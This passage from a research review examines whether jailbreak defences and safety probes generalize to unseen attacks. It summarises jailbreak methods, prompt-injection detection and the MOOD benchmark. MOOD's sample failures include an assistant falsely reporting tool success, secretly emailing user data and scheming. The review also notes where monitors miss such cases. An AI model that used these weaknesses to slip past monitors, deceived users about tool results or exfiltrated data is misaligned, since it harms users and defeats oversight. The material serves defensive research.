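If new attacks recombine old skills, developers can create many of the combinations themselves. Dabas and colleagues' method, *Adversarial Skill Compositional Training* (ASCoT), rewrites a harmful request using several primitives at once. The model then trains on many combinations instead of copies of known attacks. For the Harry Potter chatbot, the training data might include a question written in verse by a user who flatters the chatbot and claims to be a librarian.

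The team tested the method on Llama 3.1 8B and Zephyr 7B. After training, the models gave less harmful answers to attacks from unseen families, including multi-turn attacks, and over-refusal stayed low. One trained model did better than OpenAI's o4-mini on most attack families, with a similar rate of over-refusal. Covering more skills helped beyond the effect of having more data. Defending against attacks that combine many skills also required training on deeper combinations.

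These results support the hypothesis better than the reconstructions do because they show how a model responds to an unfamiliar attack, which is also what a developer most needs to know. But they don't show that the later attacks contained nothing new. A model trained on thousands of requests disguised in varied ways might learn to identify the underlying request, which would also help against new techniques.

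### A familiar attack can still succeed

The reconstructions alone don't show that a model can handle an attack. In *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment*, techniques that succeeded 14.3% of the time individually against an open OpenAI model succeeded 71.4% of the time in combination. These figures match 1/7 and 5/7, so the test may have been very small. A dictionary containing each technique would have reconstructed the combination perfectly.

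There are also far too many combinations to train on them all. A dictionary of 397 primitives yields 78,606 pairs, about 10 million triples and about 5 trillion sets of six. *A Theoretical Game of Attacks via Compositional Skills* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows mathematically that if training on one combination doesn't help with others, a defender with a limited budget falls further behind as the number of combinations grows. ASCoT can work only because training on some combinations does help with others.

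How much it helps depends on more than whether the new attack resembles the old ones. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Routine Compliance*, derive a bound for a simplified linear model. Suppose that disguising a request shifts its surface features by a typical amount $\rho$, at an angle $\alpha$ to the kinds of variation that training covered. The model's internal representation of the request then moves, on average, by at most

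$$\rho\left[\frac{\cos\alpha}{\kappa}\sqrt{\frac{\mathcal{E}}{\mu}} + L\sin\alpha\right].$$

Here $\mathcal{E}$ is the model's remaining error on its training examples, $\kappa$ measures the variation in the least-practised kind of disguise that training covered, $\mu$ measures how much the examples varied in meaning, and $L$ is the model's sensitivity to kinds of variation that training did not cover. If old techniques fully account for the new disguise, $\alpha$ is zero and the term with $L$ disappears. The other term is small only if the model learned its training examples well and those examples were varied enough. The researchers did not measure these quantities, so the bound explains how transfer could work but does not predict how much to expect.

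A close reconstruction can also lose information that a task needs. *Word Equations* (Templeton, 2020) described the embeddings of words as sparse sums of other words. "Carbon", for example, was a large amount of "nitrogen" plus smaller amounts of "fossil", "wood" and other terms. With about 20 terms per word, the rebuilt embeddings distinguished positive from negative film reviews with 83% accuracy, compared with 85% for the originals. But on analogies such as "man is to king as woman is to queen", accuracy fell from 88% to 33%. Likewise, an explanation score for a jailbreak skill doesn't show whether the unexplained part affects refusal.

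### Would any rich dictionary explain as much?

There are trillions of possible sets of six primitives, so some set may fit almost any skill fairly well. A larger dictionary also can't make the best possible fit worse, because the old primitives are still available. Explanatory power was therefore likely to increase somewhat as the team added attacks, even if those attacks shared no techniques with later ones.

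Work on sparse autoencoders, which also describe data with a sparse dictionary, shows why this matters. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated artificial data from 3,200 known features. Three of the four autoencoder designs they tested explained about 71% of the variance in the data but recovered only 7–9% of the features. On a real language model's activations, they compared fully trained autoencoders with versions that kept some components random or nearly random. The partly random versions explained 79% of the variance and scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 85% and 0.90 for the fully trained ones.

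Training a dictionary matters more on some data than on others. *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used two sets of embeddings of the Earth's surface. On one set, a dictionary of 1,024 random vectors, using 16 at a time, explained 78% of the variance, more than the 70% explained by the 16 directions along which the data varied most. On the other set, a trained dictionary explained 91.6% of the variance, compared with 53% for the random one.

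The natural control for the jailbreak dictionary would be another dictionary of 397 entries from an irrelevant source, such as a handbook of creative writing. If entries like "unreliable narrator" and "extended metaphor" explained the later attacks almost as well, the jailbreak dictionary's high score would mostly reflect how flexible such descriptions are. The cut-off date keeps later attacks out of the dictionary, but it doesn't replace this control, because a sufficiently flexible dictionary would explain those attacks anyway.

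If the pipeline tends to use the same vocabulary for every attack, it may also give new techniques familiar labels, which would make the attacks look alike. A person could check for this by describing a sample of the later attacks without seeing the dictionary.

### Attack papers that borrow from each other

Researchers who design attacks often build on earlier papers or automate what they describe, so splitting the papers by date doesn't produce two independent groups. An attack from September 2024 may share skills with one from July because its inventors knew the earlier work. In that case, the reuse comes from how researchers work rather than from a limit on the number of ways to mislead a model.

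Conversations with ordinary users would provide a more independent test. *The Art of the Jailbreak* (2026) reports that the WildJailbreak team found about 5,700 clusters of jailbreak tactics in real chatbot conversations, then combined them into new prompts. The number isn't comparable with 397, because the two projects grouped techniques differently. But researchers could take a dictionary built only from papers and check how many of these tactics it explains.

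Why attacks resemble each other may not matter to a developer, as long as real attackers also reuse old techniques. Attackers could rely on them less once models learn to resist the familiar combinations, because they would then have more reason to look for something else.

### Training only on plain harmful requests

Researchers can avoid deciding what counts as a new technique by keeping whole attack families out of training and measuring how the model responds to them. *AttentionSwitch*, from November 2026, includes an extreme version of this test, in which the harmful training examples contain no jailbreaks.

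Each attention module in a language model has many *heads* that work in parallel. AttentionSwitch leaves the model's weights unchanged and makes the output of selected heads stronger or weaker. If $o$ is a head's output at some token, the method replaces it with $\alpha o$, where

$$\alpha = \exp\!\left[\log 5 \cdot \tanh\!\left(\frac{\tilde q \cdot w}{\sqrt{d}} + b\right)\right].$$

The vector $\tilde q$ represents the head's query at that token, and $d$ is its length. Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, a head's output can shrink or grow at most fivefold. Training sets $w$ and $b$ for each head and selects the 20% of heads to adjust.

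The researchers trained the model on just 15 harmful and 15 harmless prompts. It learned to answer the harmful ones with refusals based on those it already produced, and the harmless ones with its ordinary answers. The test contained 235 harmful prompts for each of nine attack types. The table shows the percentage rejected, averaged over five open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters.

| Attack type | No defence | Trained on plain requests only |
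|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 90.4 | 99.3 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | 57.2 | 94.4 |
| Text optimized by computer (average of six types) | 74.1 | 96.7 |
| PAIR | 48.9 | 93.8 |
| **Average of all nine types** | **71.2** | **96.4** |

The average barely depended on which attacks the model trained on. It was 96.6% when the 15 harmful examples came equally from plain requests, human-written jailbreaks and one type of optimized text, 98.3% with human-written jailbreaks alone, and 97.2% with optimized text alone. After training on plain requests, refusals of harmless but alarming-sounding prompts rose only from 8.6% to 10.3%.

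This is strong evidence that a model can resist an attack family without training on it. But the undefended models already rejected 71% of the attacks, so they had plenty of refusal behaviour to strengthen. This fits the evidence that different attacks suppress a shared refusal signal.

The nine attack types are also less varied than they sound, because six of them use optimization to find text that defeats the model. When training included one of these six, the other five used new algorithms but much the same technique. PAIR was the only unseen attack that worked in a clearly different way. Training on plain requests alone was a cleaner test because it left out every kind of jailbreak.

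Results for one attack family can be misleading even when the attacker puts in a great deal of effort. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, the guard did much worse against a family that tried a median of 24 candidate prompts per request than against one that tried a median of 720. The two families also succeeded on mostly different requests. Of the 64 attempts in which at least one family succeeded, both succeeded in only three.

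AttentionSwitch was weaker when attackers could adapt to it. The researchers ran PAIR and an optimization attack directly against the defended models, which had been trained only on plain requests. The models rejected 85.2% of these attacks, compared with about 94.7% when the same two attacks were not adapted to the defense.

### Training on some kinds of incomplete prompt

Kim, Park and Choi (2026), in *Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models*, found much less transfer. They studied harmful requests that stop mid-sentence, as the harmless prompt "The author of the Harry Potter books is" does. The models often completed the sentence with harmful content and refused only after it ended. This is a case of competing objectives, because a refusal is an unlikely way to finish a sentence.

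The researchers distinguished nine kinds of phrase that invite a model to continue. They then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to refuse immediately, using 1,000 incomplete harmful requests that ended with three of these kinds. The model clearly improved on only one of the three. Among the kinds it had not seen, it improved on one and became more vulnerable to most of the others, although these changes were mostly small. It improved more on complete requests than on incomplete ones.

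Kim and colleagues think the model learned a shortcut. A distinctive phrase can become a signal to refuse, but a common one such as "for example" doesn't, because it appears in so much harmless text. Xue and colleagues found a related effect, in which harmless parts of harmful training requests became triggers for refusal. The same fine-tuning made a small Qwen3 model less safe. The researchers attribute this to a clash with the model's usual response of reinterpreting a harmful request safely instead of refusing it.

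The prompt format may also have affected the results. Chat systems normally surround each message with standard markers, which the main tests seem to have left out. With the markers, the success rate of incomplete requests on Llama fell from 57.9% to 18.2%, close to the 16.7% for complete requests. The fine-tuning examples used a third format, so poor transfer between formats could explain some of the disappointing result. On Qwen3, however, adding the markers raised the success rate of both kinds of request.

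### Why one defence transferred and the other did not

The two experiments differ in several ways at once:

| | AttentionSwitch | Tuning on incomplete prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful training examples | 15 plain requests | 1,000 unfinished requests |
| What training changes | The strength of 20% of the attention heads | Small additions to the weights throughout the model |
| Response to learn | Refusals based on the model's own | A refusal that interrupts the sentence |
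| Main difficulty of the test prompts | Disguised requests or added text | Pressure to finish a sentence |

One likely reason for the difference is that AttentionSwitch strengthened something the models already did, while Kim and colleagues asked for new behaviour that goes against pretraining. A model learns to refuse after a complete message, and this habit can carry over to a disguised message. Stopping mid-sentence to refuse may require more than strengthening that habit.

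The training method matters too. The AttentionSwitch paper compares its method with LoRA, the fine-tuning method Kim and colleagues used, which trains small additions to the weights. It applies both to Llama 3.1 8B with the same 30 examples from three attack families. LoRA lowered the average rejection rate from 87.5% to 79.2%, while AttentionSwitch raised it to 99.6%. The training prompts were identical, so their distance from the test prompts can't explain the difference.

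However, the LoRA model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 53% to 23%, which is about chance, so training had evidently damaged the model in general. Kim and colleagues used many more examples and fewer passes through them, so their model may have avoided this.

If shortcuts limit transfer, removing them from the training data should help. *DeShortcut-Align* (2026) tested this on 7-billion-parameter reasoning models. Its method blocked a larger share of unseen attacks on average, rising from 82.7% to 91.7% with supervised fine-tuning and from 92.7% to 97.7% with reinforcement learning. The test covered three attacks, two of which repeatedly rephrase the request in similar ways.

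A model can also learn to look past misleading wording without being trained on harmful requests. Wang, Xu and colleagues trained models on 72,000 trick questions, such as whether a wallet that gets lighter after shopping means its owner is healthier. Fewer than 1% of the questions concerned safety. For some models, they then added ordinary safety training on 2,500 plainly harmful requests and 2,500 sensitive but harmless ones, with no jailbreaks. For a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1, the table shows the percentage of answers that a guard model judged unsafe or controversial, and how often the model refused harmless requests.

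| Training | Strata-Sword | WildJailbreak | SafeDialBench | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 59.4 | 83.0 | 56.0 | 4.8 |
| Trick questions | 50.0 | 72.0 | 55.0 | 4.4 |
| Plain safety examples | 37.8 | 83.0 | 52.0 | 7.6 |
| Trick questions, then safety examples | 25.2 | 73.0 | 46.0 | 8.4 |

Training on plain safety examples greatly reduced harmful answers on one set of unfamiliar attacks, Strata-Sword, but made no difference on another, WildJailbreak. Training on trick questions helped on WildJailbreak, although it taught the model nothing new about what to refuse. The researchers also used a different training method for the trick questions, so the improvement may not be due to the questions alone.

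## Classifiers tested on data sources they never saw

Excluding an attack family from training is a test of generalization only if the classifier can't pass in some easier way. Researchers often build these tests by combining public datasets, so a classifier may be able to pass by recognizing which dataset a prompt came from, without recognizing harm.

*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) measured this effect on probes, the small classifiers that read a language model's activations. The study combined 18 datasets totalling about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them harmful. The harmless prompts included emails and ordinary instructions. The harmful ones included plain requests, jailbreaks and *prompt injections*, which are instructions that an attacker hides in material an AI agent will read. For each prompt, a linear probe read the final-layer activations of Llama 3.1 8B at the end of the user's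 message.

### Holding out a whole dataset

In ordinary *cross-validation*, researchers shuffle all the prompts together, split them into, say, five parts, train on four and test on the fifth, then repeat with each of the other parts as the test. Almost every test prompt then has relatives from the same dataset in the training data. In *leave-one-dataset-out* testing, researchers train on all the datasets except one and test on that one:

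$$\text{LODO}_i = \text{Metric}\left(f_{\mathcal{D}\setminus D_i},\, D_i\right).$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the whole collection, $D_i$ the held-out dataset and $f$ the probe trained on the rest.

The AUC, which is the chance that a random harmful prompt scores above a random harmless one, was 0.996 under cross-validation and 0.912 with whole datasets held out. The share of pairs that the probe ranked wrongly therefore rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. On three other models the AUC fell by 8.0 to 16.5 points. Six datasets came with their own test sets, which allows a comparison of accuracy (in percent) on single datasets:

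| Dataset | Contents | Source in training | Source held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jayavibhav | Jailbreaks and harmless prompts | 94.5 | 69.1 |
| Mosscap | Attempts to extract a password | 99.5 | 79.4 |
| Qualifire | Jailbreaks and harmless prompts | 95.8 | 77.8 |
| Enron | Ordinary work emails | 99.2 | 82.6 |
| Deepset | Prompt injections and harmless prompts | 80.2 | 77.7 |
| SafeGuard | Manipulative and harmless prompts | 97.9 | 96.7 |

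The two columns use different samples from each dataset, so the small gaps at the bottom mean little.

Part of the fall in AUC may come from combining results across datasets, because each held-out dataset gets its own probe and the probes may score on different scales. Suppose one probe gives a harmful prompt 0.3 and a harmless one 0.1, while another gives 0.9 and 0.5. Each ranks its own pair correctly, but the AUC over all four harmful-harmless pairs is 0.75, because 0.3 is below 0.5. The scales did differ, since the best threshold for a single dataset ranged from 0.01 to 0.73. Such differences would also cause trouble in real use, because developers have to set a monitor's threshold before they know what prompts will arrive.

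Accuracy ranged from 42.8% on HarmBench to 99.6% on Dolly, a set of ordinary instructions, although every held-out dataset was new to its probe. Closeness to the training data didn't explain the failures well. HarmBench and AdvBench lie close together in the model's activations, but the probe recognized 90.8% of AdvBench with HarmBench in its training data, and only 42.8% of HarmBench with AdvBench in its training data. The underlying model also mattered. With a dataset of attacks on AI agents held out, the probe caught 98.9% of the attacks when it used Llama's activations and none when it used a small Qwen model's.

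In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) found a similar drop with 29 datasets and five probe designs. AUC fell from 0.998 to an average of between 0.81 and 0.92, depending on the design. AUC could be calculated for only seven of the datasets, because the rest didn't contain both kinds of prompt. Results depended more on which dataset was left out of training than on the design. All five probes flagged at least 97% of one set of harmless conversations in which a model used tools, possibly because nearly all the long conversations of this kind in the training data were attacks. The two studies share an author and many datasets, so the second isn't an independent confirmation of the first.

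### How a prompt's source gives away its label

After Fomin merged two similar datasets, six of the remaining 17 contained only harmful prompts and five only harmless ones. In those eleven, a classifier can get the label right just by recognizing the source. Every Mosscap prompt, for instance, follows the same system message about protecting a secret password. A probe that recognized this message could label all of Mosscap correctly without detecting any attempt to get the password.

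A classifier can easily recognize which dataset a prompt came from. Using the model's activations, it was right 89.1% of the time, compared with 5.6% for guessing. Its accuracy was 96.6% when a sparse autoencoder first broke the activations down into separate concepts.

Accuracy also fell by an average of 12.5 points on five datasets that mix harmful and harmless prompts, so datasets with a single label can't be the whole explanation. A mixed dataset can have its own patterns, for example if its creators wrote the harmful prompts and copied the harmless ones from elsewhere.

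To find out which concepts depended on particular datasets, Fomin compared the probe's coefficients before and after removing each one. If $w_j$ is the coefficient of concept $j$ with all the data and $w_j^{(-i)}$ its coefficient without dataset $i$, the concept's *retention* is

$$r_j = \min_i \frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}.$$

Suppose there are three datasets, and B consists of attacks sent as emails. With invented coefficients, two concepts might look like this:

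| Concept | All data | Without A | Without B | Without C | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks the model to ignore its instructions | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.8 | 2.1 | 1.8 / 2.0 = 0.90 |
| Begins with "Subject:" | 3.0 | 2.9 | 0.3 | 3.1 | 0.3 / 3.0 = 0.10 |

The first concept keeps most of its weight whichever dataset is left out, while the second matters only because of dataset B. The study calls a concept a *dataset shortcut* if its retention is 0.5 or lower. Of the 50 concepts with the largest coefficients on each model, 14 were shortcuts on Llama (28%) and 22 on Gemma 3 27B (44%). The cut-off is arbitrary, and raising it from 0.3 to 0.7 increases the Llama figure from 14% to 56%. A genuine sign of an attack can also have low retention if only one dataset illustrates it well.

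Six of Llama's 14 shortcuts fired much more often on harmful prompts than on harmless ones, so simply comparing how often each concept appears in the two groups would not have flagged them.

### Why the gap was hard to close

Deleting all 14 shortcuts lowered the average AUC on held-out datasets only from 0.867 to 0.866, because other concepts carried much the same information. Fomin therefore doesn't claim that these shortcuts cause the gap. The shortcuts show that the probe relied on particular datasets, but why it fails on new ones is still partly unknown.

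The study tested seven remedies. One trained the probe against a second classifier, which was trained to identify the dataset. Four reweighted the training examples, one removed shortcut concepts on Gemma, and one deleted the 16 directions in the activations that best identified the dataset. The overall effects ranged from a loss of 1.75 points to a gain of 0.7.

Deleting the 16 directions did the most damage. It raised accuracy on one set of email attacks by 21.4 points but lowered it on the attacks against AI agents by 34.4 points. Deleting 16 random directions made almost no difference, so the directions that identify a dataset evidently also carry information about harm. This is to be expected, since harmful content is part of what distinguishes a dataset of jailbreaks from a dataset of work emails.

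### Harmful content or familiar phrasing?

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, tested more directly what probes learn. They used seven models with 4 to 72 billion parameters and trained each probe on one harmless dataset and one harmful one, with at most 500 prompts from each. Accuracy was above 98% on new prompts from the same two datasets. The paper reports that it fell by 15 to 99 percentage points on other datasets.

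The results are more uneven than that range suggests. Accuracy fell by 4 to 21 points on the harmless prompts in Dolly, but by 56 to 99 points on the harmful prompts in HarmBench and AdvBench. One probe flagged none of the HarmBench prompts. The probes mostly failed by classifying unfamiliar harmful requests as harmless, which is the more dangerous mistake for a monitor. But they were trained on only one harmful dataset, so they had little chance to learn what different kinds of harmful request have in common.

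The team then ran several controlled tests. In one, a classifier that only counted words and short phrases reached 84–100% accuracy on prompts from the training datasets. Vocabulary alone therefore nearly separates the datasets, but this doesn't show that the probes relied on it.

In the most informative test, GPT-4o replaced the harmful content of each request with something harmless but kept the sentence structure. For a chatbot that must decline questions about Harry Potter, an equivalent change would be from "Who wrote the Harry Potter books?" to "Who wrote the Sherlock Holmes books?" The probes still labelled 63–92% of these requests harmful. When GPT-4o also changed the phrasing, the probes correctly labelled 83–100% of them harmless. Phrasing typical of the harmful dataset therefore triggered most of the false alarms.

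The probes also flagged 40–80% of XSTest's harmless questions that contain alarming words. Their training data contained no harmless prompts phrased like the harmful ones, so phrasing predicted the label as reliably as harm did. Models trained to refuse made a similar mistake when Xue and colleagues removed the harmful part of their training requests.

Wang and colleagues asked three of the models directly whether each prompt was safe. The models were right 96.5–100% of the time on four of the datasets, including HarmBench and AdvBench, so they could recognize harmful requests that the probes often missed. The team reports no such results for the cleaned requests, which leaves it unclear whether the models would have avoided the probes' false alarms.

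### Training on harmless twins

If probes learn phrasing because it separates the training examples, developers can add harmless examples with the same phrasing. Kale and Vishwanath (2026) tried this in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, using AI agents in AgentDojo, a set of simulated applications such as banking and email. The probes had to detect when an agent had just read an injected instruction.

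The harmless examples for such probes usually come from other moments in the same attacked conversations. As a result, attacks tend to appear at particular points in the conversation and make the text longer. A classifier that used only seven numbers describing position and length, and nothing from the model, reached an AUC of 0.96–0.98, and still reached 0.91–0.96 on applications it had not trained on. Holding out whole applications did not reveal this shortcut because the same simulator had produced all of them. A leave-one-dataset-out test has the same weakness whenever the datasets share a flaw.

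To remove the shortcut, the researchers paired each attack with a *clean twin*, the same moment in the same task without the injection. They also added look-alikes, which kept the attack's formatting but replaced the attacker's instruction with a harmless notice. In applications seen during training, the probes then flagged 4–27% of clean twins across six models, down from 41–80%, and 3–16% of look-alikes, down from 92–98%. The classifier was the same, so the improvement came from the data.

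The benefit carried over only partly to new applications. The median share of clean twins flagged fell from 39% to 6%, but at the default threshold the probes also caught fewer attacks without special formatting, 58% compared with 89% before. But with a threshold set on normal traffic from the training applications, they caught 82% of the attacks that had fooled the agent, up from 69%.

Pairing examples that differ only in the words that decide the label also makes the task harder, which suggests that the usual tests are easy. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, found that on some public safety datasets a probe nearly reaches its best performance with only 32 labelled examples. They built six new datasets from such pairs. One pair is a true statement about which branch of the military a man served in and a copy that names a different branch.

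On these true and false statements, the AUC of a probe trained on a million labels rose from 0.82 on the smallest Qwen2.5 model to 0.944 on the largest. The error followed

$$1 - \text{AUC} \approx 0.15\,N^{-0.22},$$

where $N$ is the model's size in billions of parameters, so doubling the size cut the error by about 14%. Larger models also needed far fewer labels to approach their best result. But Wu and Wei tested on more pairs of the same kind, so the formula doesn't predict how a probe would do on a new source.

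### Asking the model to classify the prompt

Models often recognize harm when asked about it, and a probe can use this. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) added a short instruction after the user's message, telling the model to begin its answer by classifying the input as malicious or benign. The probe read the activations at the end of this instruction. The system then discarded the instruction, so it didn't change the answer the user received.

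Each of the 13 datasets was left out of training in turn and used to test the classifiers. For nine datasets, the harmful prompts in each were compared with a shared pool of harmless ones. The table shows averages over these nine.

| Model | Change in AUC, in points | Change in attacks caught at 1% false alarms, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | +3.8 | +19.6 |
| Gemma 4 12B | +3.2 | +24.2 |
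| Qwen3.5 9B | +0.6 | +4.5 |

On Llama, the AUC rose from 0.898 to 0.936, which removed about 37% of the ranking errors. At a 1% false positive rate, the probe caught about 51% of attacks, up from about 31%. Qwen gained little, partly because its AUC was already high.

Asking the model to sort the input into classes named only "A" and "B" raised the AUC almost as much, by 3.6 points on Llama and 2.7 on Gemma. Classifying seems to make harmful and harmless prompts easier to separate, even when the instruction doesn't mention harm. But the meaningless labels lowered the share of attacks caught on Llama by 8.4 points at the strict threshold, so naming the real classes matters for a monitor that must raise few false alarms.

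These figures don't show how much of Fomin's gap the method would close, because the datasets and AUC calculations differ. The prompts were also all in the style of ordinary chats, and David and Fomin don't claim gains for long conversations or for agents that use tools.

### Long prompts in Gemini

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash, almost entirely with short prompts, to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They then tested the probes on prompts of up to about a million tokens, in which a harmful request accompanied a large amount of ordinary code.

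A standard *attention probe* gives each token a score and a weight, then averages:

$$f = \frac{\sum_j a_j s_j}{\sum_j a_j}.$$

Suppose ten consecutive harmful tokens each have a score $s_j$ of 5 and a weight $a_j$ of 1,000, while all other tokens have a score of 0 and a weight of 1. In a prompt of 100 tokens, the weighted average is about 4.96. In a prompt of a million tokens, it is about 0.05, because the harmless tokens together outweigh the harmful ones. The team's preferred probe computes the same average within every run of ten tokens and keeps the highest result, which is 5 in both prompts.

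The next table compares these probes with an attention probe that was also trained on long prompts, and with Gemini 2.5 Flash when asked to classify the prompt itself. The first five rows show the percentage of attacks missed.

| Test | Attention probe | Ten-token windows | Attention probe, long training | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short attacks | 10.0 | 8.6 | 9.4 | 8.6 |
| Long prompts | 87.9 | 3.0 | 1.3 | 6.1 |
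| Conversations that turn harmful | 35.9 | 26.3 | 29.3 | 13.5 |
| Known jailbreaks | 2.4 | 2.4 | 3.3 | 8.7 |
| Requests disguised as stories | 43.4 | 42.5 | 35.5 | 20.7 |
| *False alarms on long harmless prompts* | 0.0 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.7 |

Long prompts were equally new to the first two probes, yet one missed 88% of the attacks and the other missed 3%. Short examples were enough for the probe to learn to recognize the harmful text, but its way of combining evidence across tokens failed on long prompts. Training on long prompts worked slightly better but cost 22 times as much.

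Keeping the highest score makes false alarms more likely on longer prompts, because they contain more harmless passages that might score high. The window probe's false alarm rate on long harmless prompts rose only to 1.2%, but another design that kept maximum scores flagged 82% of them.

The windows helped much less with the other shifts. The probe still missed about a quarter of the attacks that developed over a conversation, even though its training data included 41 examples of that type. It did barely better than the standard probe on requests disguised as stories, which are difficult because of their meaning rather than their length.

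Gemini 2.5 Flash was better at both, but running it on every prompt would cost far more. Kramár and colleagues therefore used the probe's result in clear cases and sent the uncertain ones, about 8% of prompts, to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The combination had a lower overall error than either alone, though the margins of error were wide. Google has since put probes informed by this work into Gemini.

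## Novelty detectors used as safety monitors

If a safety classifier can fail on inputs from any source it never trained on, a developer might add a second monitor that flags inputs unlike the training data. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, by Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, tests this idea with a benchmark called MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution).

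### Seven failures kept out of training

Existing guard models are hard to test on new kinds of failure because they were trained on very large safety datasets. Feng and colleagues therefore trained their own guards on a deliberately narrow set of 85,164 conversations. They took prompts from a public dataset, had a language model write answers with varying degrees of harmful intent, and had a second model rate the harm.

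MOOD then tests for seven types of failure left out of this set. Four come with unfamiliar prompts: jailbreaks, code with security holes, and two kinds of deception about tools. In one, an assistant reports that it has created a playlist even though the tool returned an error. In the other, it answers a question about prime numbers while secretly emailing the user's data to someone. The remaining three pair familiar prompts with unfamiliar answers: extreme flattery, advice that subtly manipulates the user, and scheming, where the assistant's visible reasoning reveals a hidden goal.

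To check for leaks, the team described each failure to a judge model and had it look for matches in samples of the test and training data. The judge found matches in 93–100% of the test conversations. It found them in 0.3–2.9% of the guard's training conversations for six of the failures and in 7.8% for manipulative advice. The team attributes most of the training matches to judge errors. But 7.8% of the training set is about 6,600 conversations, so even if most of those matches were errors, the guard could have seen hundreds of real examples. The guard caught 82.7% of the manipulative answers without any help, so this failure was probably not functionally novel.

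The team set each monitor's threshold so that it flagged 1% of 2,160 safe conversations like those in the training set, or about 22, and then measured recall on each type of failure. Because only familiar conversations count towards the 1%, a perfect novelty detector that could not recognise harm would still catch every excluded failure with no measured false alarms.

### Measuring distance from safe conversations

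One of the two main novelty scores was perplexity, from a language model fine-tuned on the safe conversations. The other was *Mahalanobis distance*, which takes into account how much the data normally vary in each direction. If $h$ is a conversation's activation, and $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of the activations of safe training conversations, the distance is

$$d(h) = \sqrt{(h-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(h-\mu)}.$$

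Suppose the data have two uncorrelated dimensions, with mean (0, 0) and variances 4 and 0.25. The point (3, 0) is at Mahalanobis distance $\sqrt{9/4} = 1.5$, and the point (0, 2) is at $\sqrt{4/0.25} = 4$. The second point is closer to the mean in Euclidean distance, but it is more unusual because the data vary much less in that direction.

The team took the activations from the guard itself, at the last token of the conversation. This worked better than averaging over all tokens or using the model as it was before guard training. They then added the novelty score to the guard's score:

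$$S_{\text{combined}}(x) = S_{\text{guard}}(x) + \lambda\, S_{\text{OOD}}(x).$$

Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.1 and the threshold is 7. A conversation with a guard score of −1 and a distance of 60 has a total of 5, so it passes. A conversation with the same guard score and a distance of 90 has a total of 8, so the monitor flags it. The team chose the largest $\lambda$ that did not lower recall on familiar unsafe conversations, so they did not tune it on any of the excluded failures.

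### What the detectors caught

The table shows recall in percent for guards built on Gemma 2 9B.

| Failure | Guard alone | + perplexity | + Mahalanobis | + both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar unsafe conversations | 90.8 | 91.1 | 91.3 | 91.1 |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3 | 61.1 | 64.7 | 70.0 |
| False reports about tools | 0.6 | 0.1 | 2.7 | 0.7 |
| Hidden use of tools | 2.8 | 0.1 | 8.5 | 2.2 |
| Insecure code | 0.0 | 0.1 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
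| Scheming | 37.1 | 45.7 | 47.7 | 51.4 |
| Extreme flattery | 49.9 | 58.6 | 53.8 | 59.9 |
| Manipulative advice | 82.7 | 88.1 | 87.8 | 89.7 |
| **Published average** | **38.8** | **43.1** | **44.8** | **45.7** |
| **Average of the seven excluded failures** | **31.3** | **36.3** | **38.1** | **39.2** |

The published average includes the familiar unsafe conversations. Without them, recall with both detectors rose from 31.3% to 39.2%. Most of the improvement came from jailbreaks, scheming and flattery, while insecure code and deception about tools stayed almost undetected.

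The benefit varied between models. With both detectors, a guard built on the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 slightly outperformed a guard 20 times larger that had neither, with published averages of 36.7% and 36.0%. On Gemma 2 27B, both detectors raised the average only from 40.4% to 40.8%. That model's recall on familiar unsafe conversations was the same with and without them, so the rule for choosing $\lambda$ may have allowed only a very small weight.

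The team trained five guards and took the highest of their scores, but the average fell to 37.1%. The scores were highly correlated, so the guards tended to miss the same conversations.

### Why some failures went unnoticed

Perplexity averages over all the tokens in a conversation, which dilutes a brief anomaly. Suppose a conversation has 400 tokens, each with a negative log-probability of 2, for a perplexity of $e^2 \approx 7.4$. If ten of the tokens are very surprising, at 8 each, perplexity rises only to 8.6. If 100 are mildly surprising, at 5 each, as in a gushing answer, it rises to 15.6. Feng and colleagues found the same pattern when they looked at individual tokens, with many improbable words in flattering answers and few in false reports about tools. The attention probe that missed attacks in long Gemini prompts had a similar weakness.

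An assistant's false reports about tool results are also hard to detect because each part of the conversation may be ordinary. Tools often return errors, and assistants often report that they have created a playlist. Here the error contradicts the report, but a score for unusual text may not reflect that.

For the detector based on Mahalanobis distance, the team plotted activations from a guard built on Qwen2.5 32B along the directions in which they varied most. Familiar conversations fell mostly along a line running from safe to unsafe. Flattery and manipulative advice fell near the same line, while insecure code and deception about tools fell far from it. The team reports that the detector helped most with the failures furthest from the line.

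That is true only of relative improvements. Recall on insecure code rose from 0% to 3.2%, an infinite relative increase but a small absolute one, while recall rose by 22 points on jailbreaks and 19 on scheming. The plot shows that the insecure code was unusual for the guard, but not why so little of it crossed the threshold. The guard may have scored the code as so clearly safe that adding the weighted distance did not raise the total above the threshold.

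### Would more varied training data work better?

Companies train their guards on far more types of failure than MOOD's training set contains, and variety alone might teach a guard to generalize. To test this, Feng and colleagues added the excluded types to the training data. For each type, they trained one guard with the other six added together, and six guards with just one of those six added to each. The six guards counted as catching a failure if any of them flagged it. If the single guard did better than the six, variety itself must have helped, not just a resemblance between two types of failure. The table shows recall in percent on Gemma 2 9B.

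| Failure tested | No extra types | Any of six guards | One guard, six extra types |
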